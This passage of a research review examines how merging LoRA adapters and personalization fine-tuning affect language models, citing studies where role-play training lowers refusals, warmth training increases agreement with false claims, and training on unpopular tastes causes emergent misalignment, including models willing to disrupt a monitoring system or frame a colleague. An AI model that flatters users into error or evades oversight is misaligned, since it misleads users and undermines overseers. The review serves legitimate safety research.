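When the layer's input is $(1,0)$, adapter 2 alone adds nothing to the output. The correct sum adds $(1,0)$, but the other merge adds $(1,1)$, so adapter 1's input now also produces adapter 2's output.

The cross terms can change even if each adapter behaves the same on its own. Flipping the signs of both $B_2$ and $A_2$ leaves their product unchanged, so no test of adapter 2 alone could detect the flip, but the faulty merge would then add $(1,-1)$. Which version training produces depends on the random initialization.

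Multiplying each adapter's pair of thin matrices first, then adding the full products, avoids the cross terms. *LoRI* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2025) compared the two procedures on four ordinary adapters, for language understanding, maths, code and safety. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, adding the products scored 57.8 percent with Llama-3-8B and adding the thin matrices scored 54.1. With Mistral-7B the scores were 52.4 and 48.0. On code, adding the thin matrices scored very slightly higher with both models. In the formula as published, adding the thin matrices also shrinks each adapter's own term from 0.4 to 0.16 of its strength, so the cross terms may not account for the whole difference.

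### The argument from perpendicular updates

Two weight changes $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular, or orthogonal, when $a\cdot b$, the sum of the products of their matching entries, is zero. Their cosine, $a\cdot b/(\|a\|\,\|b\|)$, is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The argument for simple addition has two premises:

1. Separately trained adapters are nearly perpendicular, because two random directions in a space of $n$ dimensions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt n$. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix that is 0.00024.
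2. Perpendicular changes don't interact, because neither has any component along the other.

If both are true, the sum of several adapters should do what each of them did alone.

*Mostly Reading* (2026) reports that adapters each trained on a single document are close to perpendicular, with a mean cosine of 0.0066 across 11,175 pairs and none above 0.013. These small cosines are weak evidence of what the adapters have learned, because the random starting values of $A$ initially confine each weight change to a few random input directions. Even if two adapters received identical training signals, different random $A$s would give them a cosine of only about $r/k$, the rank divided by the number of inputs, which is 0.002 at rank 8 with 4096 inputs. Two copies of the blunt user's module, trained on the same history from different random starts, could therefore look almost as perpendicular as modules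 for unrelated tastes.

LoRI keeps the updates nearly at right angles by leaving $A$ at its random starting values and training only $B$. The inner product of two updates equals the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $B_1^\top B_2\,A_2A_1^\top$. When the layer has many inputs and both $A$s are random, $A_2A_1^\top$ is close to zero relative to the size of the $A$s, whatever the $B$s contain. A sparse version also limits which entries of $B$ are trained. A trial run identifies the largest tenth of the entries of $B$ across the whole model, and the real run resets $B$ to zero and trains only those entries. The entries chosen for two different tasks overlap by about 1 percent.

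Zhang and colleagues merged four adapters of each kind by adding their full products. The scores below are percentages for the dense version of LoRI. The code score is the share of programs that worked on the first try.

| Model and adapters | Language understanding | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, ordinary, each alone | 87.1 | 64.4 | 34.7 |
| Llama-3, ordinary, merged | 85.0 | 57.8 | 13.0 |
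| Llama-3, LoRI, each alone | 87.3 | 63.2 | 43.2 |
| Llama-3, LoRI, merged | 83.2 | 55.8 | 40.5 |
| Mistral, ordinary, each alone | 86.9 | 57.8 | 33.8 |
| Mistral, ordinary, merged | 82.5 | 52.4 | 32.3 |
| Mistral, LoRI, each alone | 87.1 | 58.0 | 33.8 |
| Mistral, LoRI, merged | 79.3 | 52.4 | 34.4 |

On Llama-3, LoRI kept its code score impressively well after merging, losing about 6 percent while the ordinary adapters lost more than 60 percent. On Mistral, though, the ordinary adapters lost only 1.5 points in code, and on both models they matched or beat LoRI in language understanding and maths after merging. The sparse version of LoRI, with the least overlap, did worse than the dense one on Llama-3 (45.2 in maths and 34.3 in code), although it was also merged at a lower strength, 0.3 instead of 0.4. Ordinary adapters are probably close to perpendicular already, so something else about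 LoRI, perhaps the tighter limits on its training, may have protected the code score.

Cao, Truong and Lizarraga (2025), in *Efficient Modular Learning through Naive LoRA Summation*, tested plain addition of adapters on GPT-2 Small, a model with 117 million weights. They trained rank-4 adapters on questions and answers in maths, medicine and finance, then compared the sum of two adapters with one adapter trained on both subjects' data. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Compared with joint training, the sum had 9.1 percent lower perplexity for maths and medicine, but 4.5 percent higher for maths and finance and 27.6 percent higher for finance and medicine.

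The results got worse as the adapters' typical cosine rose from 0.051 to 0.058 to 0.071, as expected from the argument, but three pairs would fall in that order by chance one time in six. Cao and colleagues fit a straight line to the three points, which gives an impossible 106 percent fall in perplexity at a cosine of zero. Summing all three adapters was 50 percent worse than joint training. When they instead added a two-subject adapter to an adapter for the remaining subject, the combination with the middle cosine did best of the three. Perplexities ran from about 90 to almost 500, so none of these models predicted the text well.

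### Perpendicular updates that interfere

The premise that perpendicular changes don't interact is false in general, because the interaction depends on $a^\top Hb$, not $a\cdot b$. The two-weight score $s=xy$ from earlier is a counterexample.

Suppose a layer computes the informality of a reply as $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Both weights start at zero, the input is $(1,1)$, and the blunt user wants an informality of 1. Her module for chatting with friends changes the weights by $a=(1,0)$, and her module for work email changes them by $b=(0,1)$. The two changes are perpendicular, and either one alone gives an informality of 1. Together they give 2, which might mean slang where she wanted plain speech. If the score is the squared error, $(w_1+w_2-1)^2$, then the base scores 1, each module alone scores 0, and the pair scores 1. The interaction is $1-0-0+1=2$. Every entry of $H$ is 2 here, so $a^\top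 Hb$ is also 2.

The modules interfere because both respond to the same input, and the angle between their weight changes doesn't reveal that. *Unraveling LoRA Interference* (2025) makes this point about real adapters. If $h_1$ is an input from the first adapter's task, the merged layer computes

$$(W_0 + B_1A_1)\,h_1 + B_2A_2\,h_1.$$

The first part is what the first adapter would have produced alone, and the second part is a disturbance. The disturbance disappears if $A_2h_1$ is zero, meaning that the second adapter doesn't respond to the first one's inputs. A maths adapter and a translation adapter might come close to this, but two tone modules probably can't, since both have to act on nearly every request.

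Adding perpendicular adapters can have a cost even where their tasks don't overlap. *A Margin Perspective on LoRA* (2026) derives it for a simplified model in which the tasks are strictly orthogonal. The margin is how far the right answer leads its nearest rival, relative to the size of the weights. If $s_0$ is the strength of the original weights and $s_1,\dots,s_T$ are the strengths of the adapters, then task $j$ keeps the fraction

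$$\frac{s_j}{\sqrt{s_0^2 + s_1^2 + \dots + s_T^2}}$$

of the margin its adapter would have by itself. With all strengths equal, one adapter keeps 71 percent of its margin and each of four keeps 45 percent. A smaller margin doesn't make an answer wrong, but it leaves less room for other disturbances.

### Forcing adapters to be perpendicular

If overlap between adapters were the main cause of interference, removing it should help. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, removed it completely in an image generator, using 30 adapters that each taught the model one concept. Their method, Orthogonal Monte Carlo Dropout, randomly assigns each coordinate of a layer's output to one of two adapters and deletes the other adapter's contribution there. It doubles the remaining values to keep the overall scale. The two outputs then share no nonzero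 coordinate, so they are exactly perpendicular. As a control, they used ordinary dropout, which also deleted half of each adapter's output but chose what to delete independently for each adapter, so the remaining halves could overlap.

Five people compared images from all 435 pairs of concepts, four images to a pair, and chose the one that showed both concepts better. They preferred plain addition to the orthogonal method 81.3 percent of the time, but deleting half of the output lowers image quality, so this isn't a fair test of perpendicularity. The comparison with the control is fairer, and they preferred the orthogonal method 52.7 percent of the time. That is close to the smallest lead detectable with 1,740 independent comparisons, so any benefit is small.

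Other studies on images disagree. In *LILAC* (2026), an ordinary merge matched or beat a merge of orthogonal adapters at every rank tested. But *A Diffusion-Driven Fine-Grained Nodule Synthesis Framework for Enhanced Lung Nodule Detection* (2026) reports that simple averaging worked better on adapters for synthetic chest X-rays when they had been trained with a penalty on overlap. The penalty compares the adapters during training, so they could adjust to each other, and this may explain the gain better than the final angle between them does. This mutual adjustment would be hard to reproduce in a service whose users' adapters are trained months apart.

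*PermDoRA* (Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of merging language-model adapters for subjects such as art and history. One averages the weight changes, and the other, called geometry-aware, averages their directions and sizes separately. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, merging two subjects in Llama-3.1-8B gave an accuracy of 0.0053 with both methods. On Mistral-7B, plain averaging gave 0.0124 and the geometry-aware method 0.0123. The two methods also performed similarly when merging three subjects. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues conclude that adapters interfere mainly through the nonlinear processing they share, and that the geometry of the weights matters less.

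That may well be right, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. An accuracy of 0.0053 means about one right answer in 190, and two methods that both fail will get similar scores. The paper also reports the gain from an unmerged Llama adapter as 1.1 percentage points in one table and 11.8 in another, so it is hard to say how much the merge destroyed. The two methods also hardly differ in what matters here, the direction of the merged change. If two changes are the same size, averaging them and averaging their directions give the same direction, whatever the angle between them, and only the strength differs. *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces* (2026) supports the conclusion somewhat better. It finds that merging can make a model show reasoning traces again and attributes this to conflicts in the activations of the model's last layers.

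### Merging four public adapters

In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) tested how merging adapters into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct affected abilities the model already had. They used four adapters from a public library, for maths, code, general language tasks and medicine. Merging all four at full strength cut accuracy on the maths test GSM8K from 0.707 to 0.603, and on the programming test HumanEval from 0.628 to 0.445.

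Tests of single adapters suggest that the merged model's drop in GSM8K score is the sum of the adapters' separate effects rather than interference between them. Alone, the general language adapter lowered the score by 5.3 points, the maths adapter by 4.7 and the code adapter by 2.2, while the medical adapter raised it by 1.6. These effects sum to a loss of 10.6 points, and the merged model lost 10.5. The interaction is therefore practically zero in percentage points, and separate tests would have predicted the result. The same check isn't possible for HumanEval, where only the code adapter was tested alone. It lost 3.0 points, while the merged model lost 18.3.

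If each adapter causes damage independently of the others, removing the overlap between them can't help much. Aharon and colleagues tried removing it with a merge that strips from each new adapter any output directions that earlier adapters already use. In a rerun of the experiment, this merge raised the GSM8K score from 0.615 to 0.635 and left HumanEval unchanged at 0.476.

Gentler merging improved the GSM8K score far more. Running all four adapters at half strength brought it back to 0.705, and TIES, which discards small and conflicting entries, brought it to 0.712. HumanEval recovered only partly, to 0.561 at half strength and 0.543 with TIES. DARE, which deletes entries at random and scales up the rest, did little better than full-strength addition on either test.

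At half strength, the measured loss was 0.2 points, less than simple rules would predict. The loss would have been about 5 points if the damage were proportional to strength, and about 2.6 if it grew with the square of strength. However, GSM8K dropped again to 0.675 at a strength of 0.3, so the half-strength result may be partly luck. There was also little to lose by weakening these adapters, because none of them improved its own subject by clearly more than the margin of error. Halving the strength of a preference module that works might give a user who wants blunt answers only half the bluntness.

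The most practical finding is that a single defective adapter can greatly reduce a combined model's accuracy. The original set of four included two adapters that Aharon and colleagues later rejected. With those two in place of the code and medical adapters, GSM8K accuracy fell by 21.7 points instead of 9.2. One of the two changed the model too little to have any effect. The other, which caused nearly all of the extra loss, had been trained on Llama-3 but was publicly listed for Llama-3.1. Adding it to the four sound adapters lowered GSM8K accuracy from 0.615 to 0.381. A quick test on ten short prompts didn't expose the defect because the adapter altered the model's next-word predictions no more than sound adapters did.

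Two simple checks would have caught both faults: whether the adapter's settings file lists the right base model, and whether the adapter's weight change is large enough to matter. Aharon and colleagues sampled 80 adapters from searches for two base models, and only six passed. Most of those that failed were made for a different model or version, and many presumably work well with it. Updating a shared model after users' modules have been trained on it could create the same mismatch.

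### Choosing adapters for each request

Merging fewer adapters is another way to limit the damage. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) stores each document in a separate adapter and tests merges of one to five adapters. Answers were best with one adapter and got worse with each addition, even though every adapter held material the question required.

Lee, Das and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA on the Go*, propose choosing adapters separately for each request. Their system, LoGo, holds 260 adapters trained on different language tasks. When a request arrives, it runs the model once with all of them attached and measures the size of each adapter's output in the last block of layers. It then keeps the 20 adapters with the largest outputs and averages those outputs, giving larger ones more weight. Selecting and combining the adapters this way requires no additional training.

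They expect less interference because an adapter that hardly responds to a request gets little or no weight, and because adapters are combined separately for each request instead of being merged permanently. They also found that only about 16 percent of adapter pairs in the chosen sets pushed the activations in opposing directions. That check misses the kind of interference in the informality example, where two modules push the same way and overshoot. The weighted average guards against this because its weights sum to one, so the two informality modules, at half strength each, would together give exactly 1.

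Lee and colleagues tested adapters for maths, medical questions and creative writing on one another's tasks to show that the wrong adapter does harm. The base model scored 3.8 percent on GSM8K, and its score fell to 2.4 percent with the medical adapter and 1.4 percent with the writing adapter. The base score was so low that there was little performance to lose, and the wrong adapters slightly improved results on creative writing.

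With Llama-3.1-8B, LoGo's weights for 20 adapters beat equal weights in all five groups of tasks, by 0.6 to 4.4 points. This supports the idea that irrelevant adapters interfere and that giving them less weight helps. But using a single adapter isn't necessarily best. LoGo's combination clearly beat the adapter it ranked highest in three groups (by almost 10 points in turning structured data into text), tied in one, and lost by 5 points on a set of hard reasoning puzzles.

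It is less clear that the method would suit preference modules. The size of an adapter's output shows how strongly it responds to a request, but Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't separate topic from style or skill. A bluntness module would probably respond strongly to most requests, including a request for a condolence letter, when its owner would rather switch it off. A strong response also isn't always useful. The maths adapter that lowered GSM8K scores in the audit was about ten times the size of the other three, so LoGo might well have selected it for maths problems.

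Choosing adapters separately for each request also makes it harder to test combinations in advance. There are more than $10^{29}$ ways to pick 20 adapters out of 260, and the weights vary as well. A developer can therefore test the selection procedure on sample requests, but not every combination it might produce.

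## What preference training alone does to safety

A single preference module may, on its own, change how often a model refuses. Measuring this main effect takes only two models, one with the module and one without. The most direct experiment would train adapters on real users' histories, attach each to a safety-trained chat model, and send the model harmful requests. None of the studies reviewed did this. They used substitutes for a user's preferences, such as reward models fitted to individual annotators, fictional characters, a warm manner, and odd tastes in art and music.

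### Reward models fitted to one person

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, came closest to real users, but they trained reward models, which score answers, instead of chat models, which write them. If a user prefers answer $y^+$ to answer $y^-$ for a request $x$, training adjusts the reward $r$ to make that choice more probable under

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\bigl(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

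A lead of 2 points, for example, means an 88 percent chance that the user picks the first answer.

They compared eight methods, including one reward model for everybody, a separate one for each user, and shared models that take the user's identity as an extra input. The three datasets differ in where the preferences come from and in how much users disagree:

| Dataset | Whose preferences | Choices on which anyone dissents | Choices on which at least 30% dissent | How often the majority's choice matches a given user's |
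|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | Invented users who differ in the expertise, detail and style they want | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| TL;DR | Five human annotators comparing summaries of Reddit posts | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |
| Personal-LLM | Eight existing reward models standing in for users | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |

Personalization helped most on P-SOUPS and little on TL;DR. Separate reward models did well, but the best shared method outperformed them by up to 6 percent.

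To look for side effects, Dong and colleagues took a reward model that already did well on safety and reasoning and fine-tuned it for individual users. They then tested it on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which the better answer should get the higher score. Accuracy on safety and reasoning fell by up to 20 percent after training on P-SOUPS or Personal-LLM, but hardly changed after training on TL;DR. They call this drop a "personalization tax". They tested only the method that uses a separate model for each user, so the other seven could be better or worse.

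The P-SOUPS preferences are as harmless as the blunt user's. But a user's choices between a short and a long explanation, for example, don't train the reward model to rank a refusal above a harmful answer, so training on them can change how it ranks the two. RewardBench's safety questions also include harmless ones that sound dangerous, where the helpful answer should rank higher, so a lower score could partly come from favoring refusals too much.

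Dong and colleagues connect the tax to disagreement among users, but the figures only loosely support this. Users split strongly on fewer choices in Personal-LLM than in TL;DR, yet the tax appeared in Personal-LLM. One of its simulated users agrees with the majority only 33 percent of the time. If that user accounted for much of the loss, users with unusual preferences would have the models that lost the most safety. TL;DR is the only dataset from real people and the only one limited to summaries. Either difference could explain why its reward models stayed stable.

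A worse reward model affects a chat model only if a developer uses it to train the chat model. A large $\beta$ in the RLHF objective would keep the chat model close to its safety-trained copy, which would limit both the damage and how far the model could adapt to the user.

### Ninety-five characters

In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct separately on 95 characters from RoleBench, a collection of dialogues in the voices of well-known figures, most of them from films. They then sent each model the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench. On average, refusals fell from 98.46 percent to 74.78 percent, so the share of requests that a model did not refuse rose about sixteenfold. The role-play score, which measures overlap with reference answers, rose from 19.6 to 27.3.

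The average probably comes from full fine-tuning, not from adapters. In a closer study of ten characters, full fine-tuning lowered AdvBench refusals to 76.4 percent, while rank-32 LoRA adapters lowered them only to 87.8 percent. A preference module stored as an adapter might therefore do less damage to safety. But the pattern reversed on Gemma-2, where the refusal rate was 85.0 percent with adapters and 93.1 percent with full fine-tuning.

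Refusals fell most in the models trained as villains. The model trained as Freddy Krueger, the killer in *A Nightmare on Elm Street*, refused 23.5 percent of harmful requests, and the one trained as Gaston, the boastful hunter in *Beauty and the Beast*, refused 44.7 percent. The Stephen Hawking model refused 88.9 percent and the Queen Catherine model 94.0 percent. None of these rates is possible with AdvBench's 520 prompts, so they probably come from BeaverTails, another set of harmful requests, on which the original model refused 91.4 percent. If so, the Queen Catherine model refused slightly more often than the original.

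Zhao and colleagues trained all the characters by the same procedure, so these differences suggest that what a module teaches affects safety. But they did not compare the characters with ordinary dialogue in an assistant's voice, so some of the average fall in safety may come from fine-tuning itself.

The refusal rate also exaggerates the harm, because GPT-4o judged only whether each answer explicitly rejected the request. When asked what would happen if someone gave their mother bleach to drink, the Gaston model responded with laughter and the boast that "no one drinks like Gaston". That answer is appalling and counts as a failure to refuse, but it wouldn't help anyone poison someone. The original model didn't refuse the same question either, but gave a clear warning. Other answers were plainly harmful. Two of the Hawking models, both trained with existing methods for preserving safety,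 gave steps for making bullets for a 3D-printed gun.

Zhao and colleagues also tried five jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. The original Llama-3 refused 78.8 percent of these prompts on average. Full fine-tuning on the ten characters lowered that to 46.1 percent, and LoRA to 73.3 percent.

### A remedy that adapts to the character

Their remedy, Safety-Aware Role-Play Fine-Tuning or SaRFT, finds the training examples most likely to weaken safety and limits what the model learns from them. It works in five steps:

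1. Give the original model a description of the character. Call the resulting probabilities $\pi_{\text{role}}$.
2. Give it the same description plus instructions to be dishonest, to be disrespectful, and to answer everything regardless of law or morals. Call these probabilities $\pi_{\text{unsafe}}$.
3. For each question $x$ and reply $y$ in the training data, compare both with the original model without any such prompt, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

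$$s_{\text{role}} = \log \pi_{\text{role}}(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x), \qquad s_{\text{unsafe}} = \log \pi_{\text{unsafe}}(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

4. Put the example in a risky subset $D_h$ if $s_{\text{unsafe}}$ is larger than $s_{\text{role}}$.
5. Train on all the examples, with a penalty on the risky ones:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{KL}}.$$

$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual training loss, which falls as the model makes the character's replies more probable. $L_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model's predictions on the risky examples have moved from the original model's, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of that penalty.

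Because $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ appears in both scores, it cancels out of the comparison. An example is risky exactly when adding the unsafe instructions to the character description makes its reply more probable. If one of Gaston's boasts has a probability of 0.003 with the description alone and 0.004 with the unsafe instructions added, it goes into the risky subset. SaRFT put about 41 percent of Gaston's examples and 20 percent of Hawking's in this subset. The method needs no separate collection of harmful requests.

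Zhao and colleagues tested SaRFT on the ten characters. The table gives the results for LoRA adapters, with refusals averaged over AdvBench, BeaverTails and a third set of harmful requests:

| Model | Refusals: original | Ordinary adapter | SaRFT | Role-play score: original | Ordinary adapter | SaRFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.1% | 83.3% | 93.6% | 21.5 | 27.6 | 26.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.3% | 83.0% | 92.9% | 18.8 | 26.6 | 25.5 |
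| Gemma-2-9B | 98.1% | 85.7% | 97.0% | 19.9 | 29.4 | 28.0 |

An ordinary adapter lowered refusals by 11 to 12 points, while SaRFT lowered them by only 1 to 2 points and kept 80 to 86 percent of the gain in role-play. An older method, SEAL, ranks training examples using outside safety data. It matched SaRFT's refusals on Llama-3 and Gemma-2 but had lower role-play scores, 24.2 and 26.3.

With full fine-tuning on Llama-3, selecting risky examples accounted for less than a third of SaRFT's safety gain. Average refusals were 73.0 percent after ordinary training and 87.1 percent with SaRFT. When Zhao and colleagues applied the penalty to a random subset of the same size, refusals were 82.9 percent. About 10 of the 14 points therefore came from keeping the model close to its original predictions on some of the data, regardless of which examples were used. Choosing the risky ones added the other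 4 points and also improved the role-play score.

A service could use the same method for real users by replacing the character description with a written summary of each user's history. But Zhao and colleagues chose $\lambda$ separately for each character, and doing that for every user would mean training and testing several versions of each module.

### Warm and cold models

Most users would rather ask for a friendly tone than for a film villain's. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models to sound warmer, four of them with LoRA adapters. They used 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations, each rewritten to sound more empathetic while keeping its content. The study later appeared in *Nature*, according to the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026).

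On AdvBench, the warm models refused about as often as the originals, so a developer who ran only a refusal test would have approved them. But on questions with checkable answers, their error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average, and 8.6 points higher on medical exam questions. The gap grew to 11 points when users stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, and to 11.9 points when they mentioned that they were sad.

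Training for warmth made the models agree more with false claims, although nobody had trained them to agree. None of the reviewed studies trained agreement itself as a preference.

The closest thing to a test of the blunt user's module is a control in the same study. Ibrahim and colleagues had the same replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral, and trained two of the five models on them. The effect on errors ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. Bluntness therefore did little harm to accuracy and sometimes improved it, which suggests that fine-tuning itself didn't cause the warm models' errors. But this comparison measured only accuracy, and a blunt model could get its facts right and still refuse less often.

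Refusals may have survived here, unlike in the role-play study, because the warm replies kept the content of an assistant's answers, while the role-play data replaced the assistant with a different character. This would fit the idea that safety depends partly on what sort of character the training examples suggest. The strangest evidence for that idea comes from training on odd tastes.

### Unpopular tastes and emergent misalignment

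*Emergent misalignment* is when a model trained on a narrow set of examples starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes their experiment, in which training on 6,000 examples of insecure code led a model to praise dictators and recommend crimes. Most of the effect disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course.

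In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Woodruff (2025) noticed that emergently misaligned models also tended to like unpopular art and music. Woodruff then tried the reverse, training GPT-4.1 only on unpopular tastes. In a typical example, the user asks what kind of music the model likes, and the answer is "Out-of-tune recorder solos." Nothing in the data was harmful, and no answer went against what the user wanted. After this training, 15.9 percent of the model's answers to the standard test questions were misaligned.

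As a control, Woodruff trained the model on popular tastes, stated in the same contexts and just as strongly, and got notably fewer misaligned answers. Training on unpopular tastes still caused misalignment when the answers were longer and milder, and it did so in a second model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, as well.

Unlike a refusal test, the standard test for emergent misalignment uses open-ended questions, most of them harmless, and a judge model scores how far each answer conflicts with human values. A user could therefore encounter emergent misalignment without asking for anything harmful, and a harmful-response rate would not measure it.

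Later experiments found the effect again, but its size depends on the model and the scoring. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) reports it in GPT-4.1 and finds no emergent misalignment after training on popular tastes. For *Position*, a critique of research that describes models in human terms, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) trained a LoRA adapter for Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 examples of unpopular tastes. Of 918 coherent answers, 54 (5.9 percent) were misaligned. Another 282 answers failed the coherence check, which may mean the adapter had damaged the model more generally.

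A second adapter from Gupta and colleagues, trained on just 200 harmless answers with a scatological theme, gave 4.5 percent. They didn't train on ordinary tastes for comparison, so their results don't show whether unpopularity was the cause.

The percentages from different papers are not comparable. The judge scores each answer's alignment from 0 to 100, and Tan and colleagues count scores below 50 as misaligned, while Gupta and colleagues count only those below 30. When Gupta and colleagues rescored the same answers with different judges and rules, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 percent.

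In the largest of these effects, the model also became willing to act badly. Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on the unpopular tastes, and its average score across four measures of misalignment rose from 0.03 to 0.49. The measures were the standard open questions, the error rate on TruthfulQA (a test of common misconceptions), and two written scenarios, one in which the model could disrupt a system that monitors it and one in which it could frame a colleague to gain more power in a company.

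Harmless adapters usually don't cause emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) trained 104 adapters on harmless versions of datasets that do cause it, keeping the same prompts and format. Their misalignment scores changed by −0.023 on average, and 103 of the scores rose by no more than 0.090. The exception was a Ministral-3-14B adapter trained on secure code, whose score rose by 0.275. Developers can therefore expect most harmless modules to pass this kind of test, but they still need to run it.

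### A character, or a habit of saying unpopular things

One explanation is character inference. A language model can imitate many characters, and safety training makes one of them, a helpful and harmless assistant, the default. Fine-tuning on answers that this assistant would rarely give makes other characters more likely, so the model also becomes more likely to produce the other things those characters tend to say.

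Bayes' rule gives a rough picture of this. For two possible characters, an assistant and a provocateur,

$$\text{new odds of the provocateur} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{provocateur})}{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{assistant})}.$$

Suppose the odds that the model is playing the provocateur rather than the assistant start at 1 to 10,000, and the provocateur is 20 times as likely to praise out-of-tune recorders. After one such answer the odds are 1 to 500, and after four they are 16 to 1. A popular taste leaves the odds unchanged if both characters would express it equally often. Gradient training doesn't carry out this calculation, but the example shows how harmless answers can be evidence of a harmful character.

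The explanation depends on which character the training strengthens. A kind eccentric might also like recorder solos, so the explanation has to assume that the model associates odd tastes more with people who want to provoke. A commenter on Woodruff's post suggested that the most salient character is someone "cartoonishly evil". The curt answers without caveats that the blunt user prefers might suggest a busy expert or someone with contempt for rules, and only the second would be likely to weaken refusals.

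The best evidence for character inference is an experiment in which Tan and colleagues added the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples and left it out during testing. Misalignment fell substantially, even with the unpopular tastes, which the model still learned. Their explanation is that the line already supplies a malicious character, so training changes the model's default one less. The wording matters, since a similar line that didn't mention the flaws in the code didn't help in the experiments on insecure code.

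But this protection can be incomplete. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models whose training data led them to identify as Hitler. With one such line added in training, misaligned answers fell from 11 percent to 2 percent in ordinary use, but rose to 13 percent when testers put certain instructions in the prompt.

A competing explanation is that the model only learned to say unpopular things. Praising a dictator and liking accordion polka are both unpopular, but a judge marks only the praise as misaligned. Another commenter on Woodruff's post proposed a test using opinions that are unpopular but well-meant, such as that "follow your passion" is poor career advice. A model that had learned to be unpopular should keep criticizing the advice, while one that had taken on an evil character might start recommending it. This test would distinguish the two explanations better than the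 usual questions, where an evil answer is nearly always unpopular too.

The TruthfulQA results are some evidence against the rival reading, that the model merely learned to contradict popular opinion. The wrong answers on that test are mostly popular misconceptions, so such a model should avoid them. Yet Tagade and colleagues found that training on unpopular tastes increased errors there too. The rival reading also doesn't easily explain framing a colleague, which is very different from having odd opinions.

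General damage from fine-tuning could also explain the errors. Gupta and colleagues note that they cannot tell from their results whether a model took on a new character, lost some of its safety training, or lost ability. Tagade and colleagues conclude that the training behind emergent misalignment destabilized the assistant's character without putting a coherent evil one in its place. They asked each model "Who are you?" a hundred times, and most of the models with emergent misalignment gave many different answers and often failed to name their developer. Nearly all also lost the ability to tell their own writing from another model's.

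Studies of models' internals also disagree about whether emergent misalignment is a change of persona. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, could raise or lower misalignment by adjusting internal features linked to personas such as sarcastic or deceptive ones. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the effect is fundamentally different from a persona change. They could predict it from how close a test question was to the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and "evilness". If they are right, tests of a preference module should include questions close to the subjects its owner trained it on.

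The control with popular tastes makes it unlikely that fine-tuning on short opinions is enough by itself, and the results on framing and sabotage suggest some change in the model's character rather than a habit of giving unpopular answers. It is less clear how much of this applies to a real user, because Woodruff's data consisted entirely of tastes chosen for being unpopular, while a person's history would normally mix odd preferences with ordinary ones.

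Further harmless training can undo the effect if it comes afterwards. When Tagade and colleagues retrained the misaligned GPT-4.1 on correct financial or medical advice, general knowledge questions, or recognizing its own writing, average misalignment fell from 0.49 to between 0.05 and 0.08. Harmless training before the training on unpopular tastes also lowered the average, but with some of these materials one of the four measures got worse. On Qwen2.5-32B, training on correct financial advice repaired most of the damage from risky financial advice when it came second, but made the damage worse when it came first.

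## Merging modules into a safety-trained model

Developers who merge preference modules want each module's weight to have a predictable effect. For example, more weight on a "concise" module should shorten answers without causing other unexpected changes. Merging often works roughly this way for the preferences themselves, but most of the experiments that found this did not test the merged models on harmful requests. In those that did measure safety, it sometimes dropped suddenly while other scores hardly changed.

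### Preferences that blend

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, trained one adapter for each of six preferences, arranged in three opposed pairs. The answers should suit a schoolchild or a PhD student, be brief or full, and sound friendly or unfriendly. Taking one preference from each pair gives eight possible users. GPT-4 supplied the training signal by picking the answer that better fitted each preference. To serve a user, Jang and colleagues averaged the weights of the three matching models. The shares in the average sum to one, so the result is

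$$\theta_0 + w_1\tau_1 + w_2\tau_2 + w_3\tau_3, \qquad w_1+w_2+w_3=1,$$

and with equal shares each preference acts at a third of its full strength.

Jang and colleagues compared the merged models with five other methods on 50 open-ended prompts for each of the eight users. With GPT-4 as judge, the merged models had the highest average win rate, 55.2 percent. With human judges, they averaged 55.3 percent, behind the 58.7 percent of a single model trained on all eight combinations. Merging required less retraining when the researchers added two more styles, sassy and sarcastic. They had to retrain the single model on 16 combinations, but merging needed only two new adapters. The merged models still won 59 percent of the GPT-4 comparisons with the single model, excluding ties.

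These win rates are a lenient test of blending. An answer wins if it does better on two of the user's preferences and worse on the third, so a merged model could ignore one preference and still win. Jang and colleagues also used the same 50 prompts to choose which version of each trained model to keep, which may have inflated the scores of all the trained methods.

To check for side effects, they asked GPT-4 which answers were better in general, regardless of the user's preferences. Ordinary RLHF did best, and the merged models did about as well as the model they started from. The study did not measure safety, which is a pity because its combination of brief and unfriendly answers is close to what the blunt user wants.

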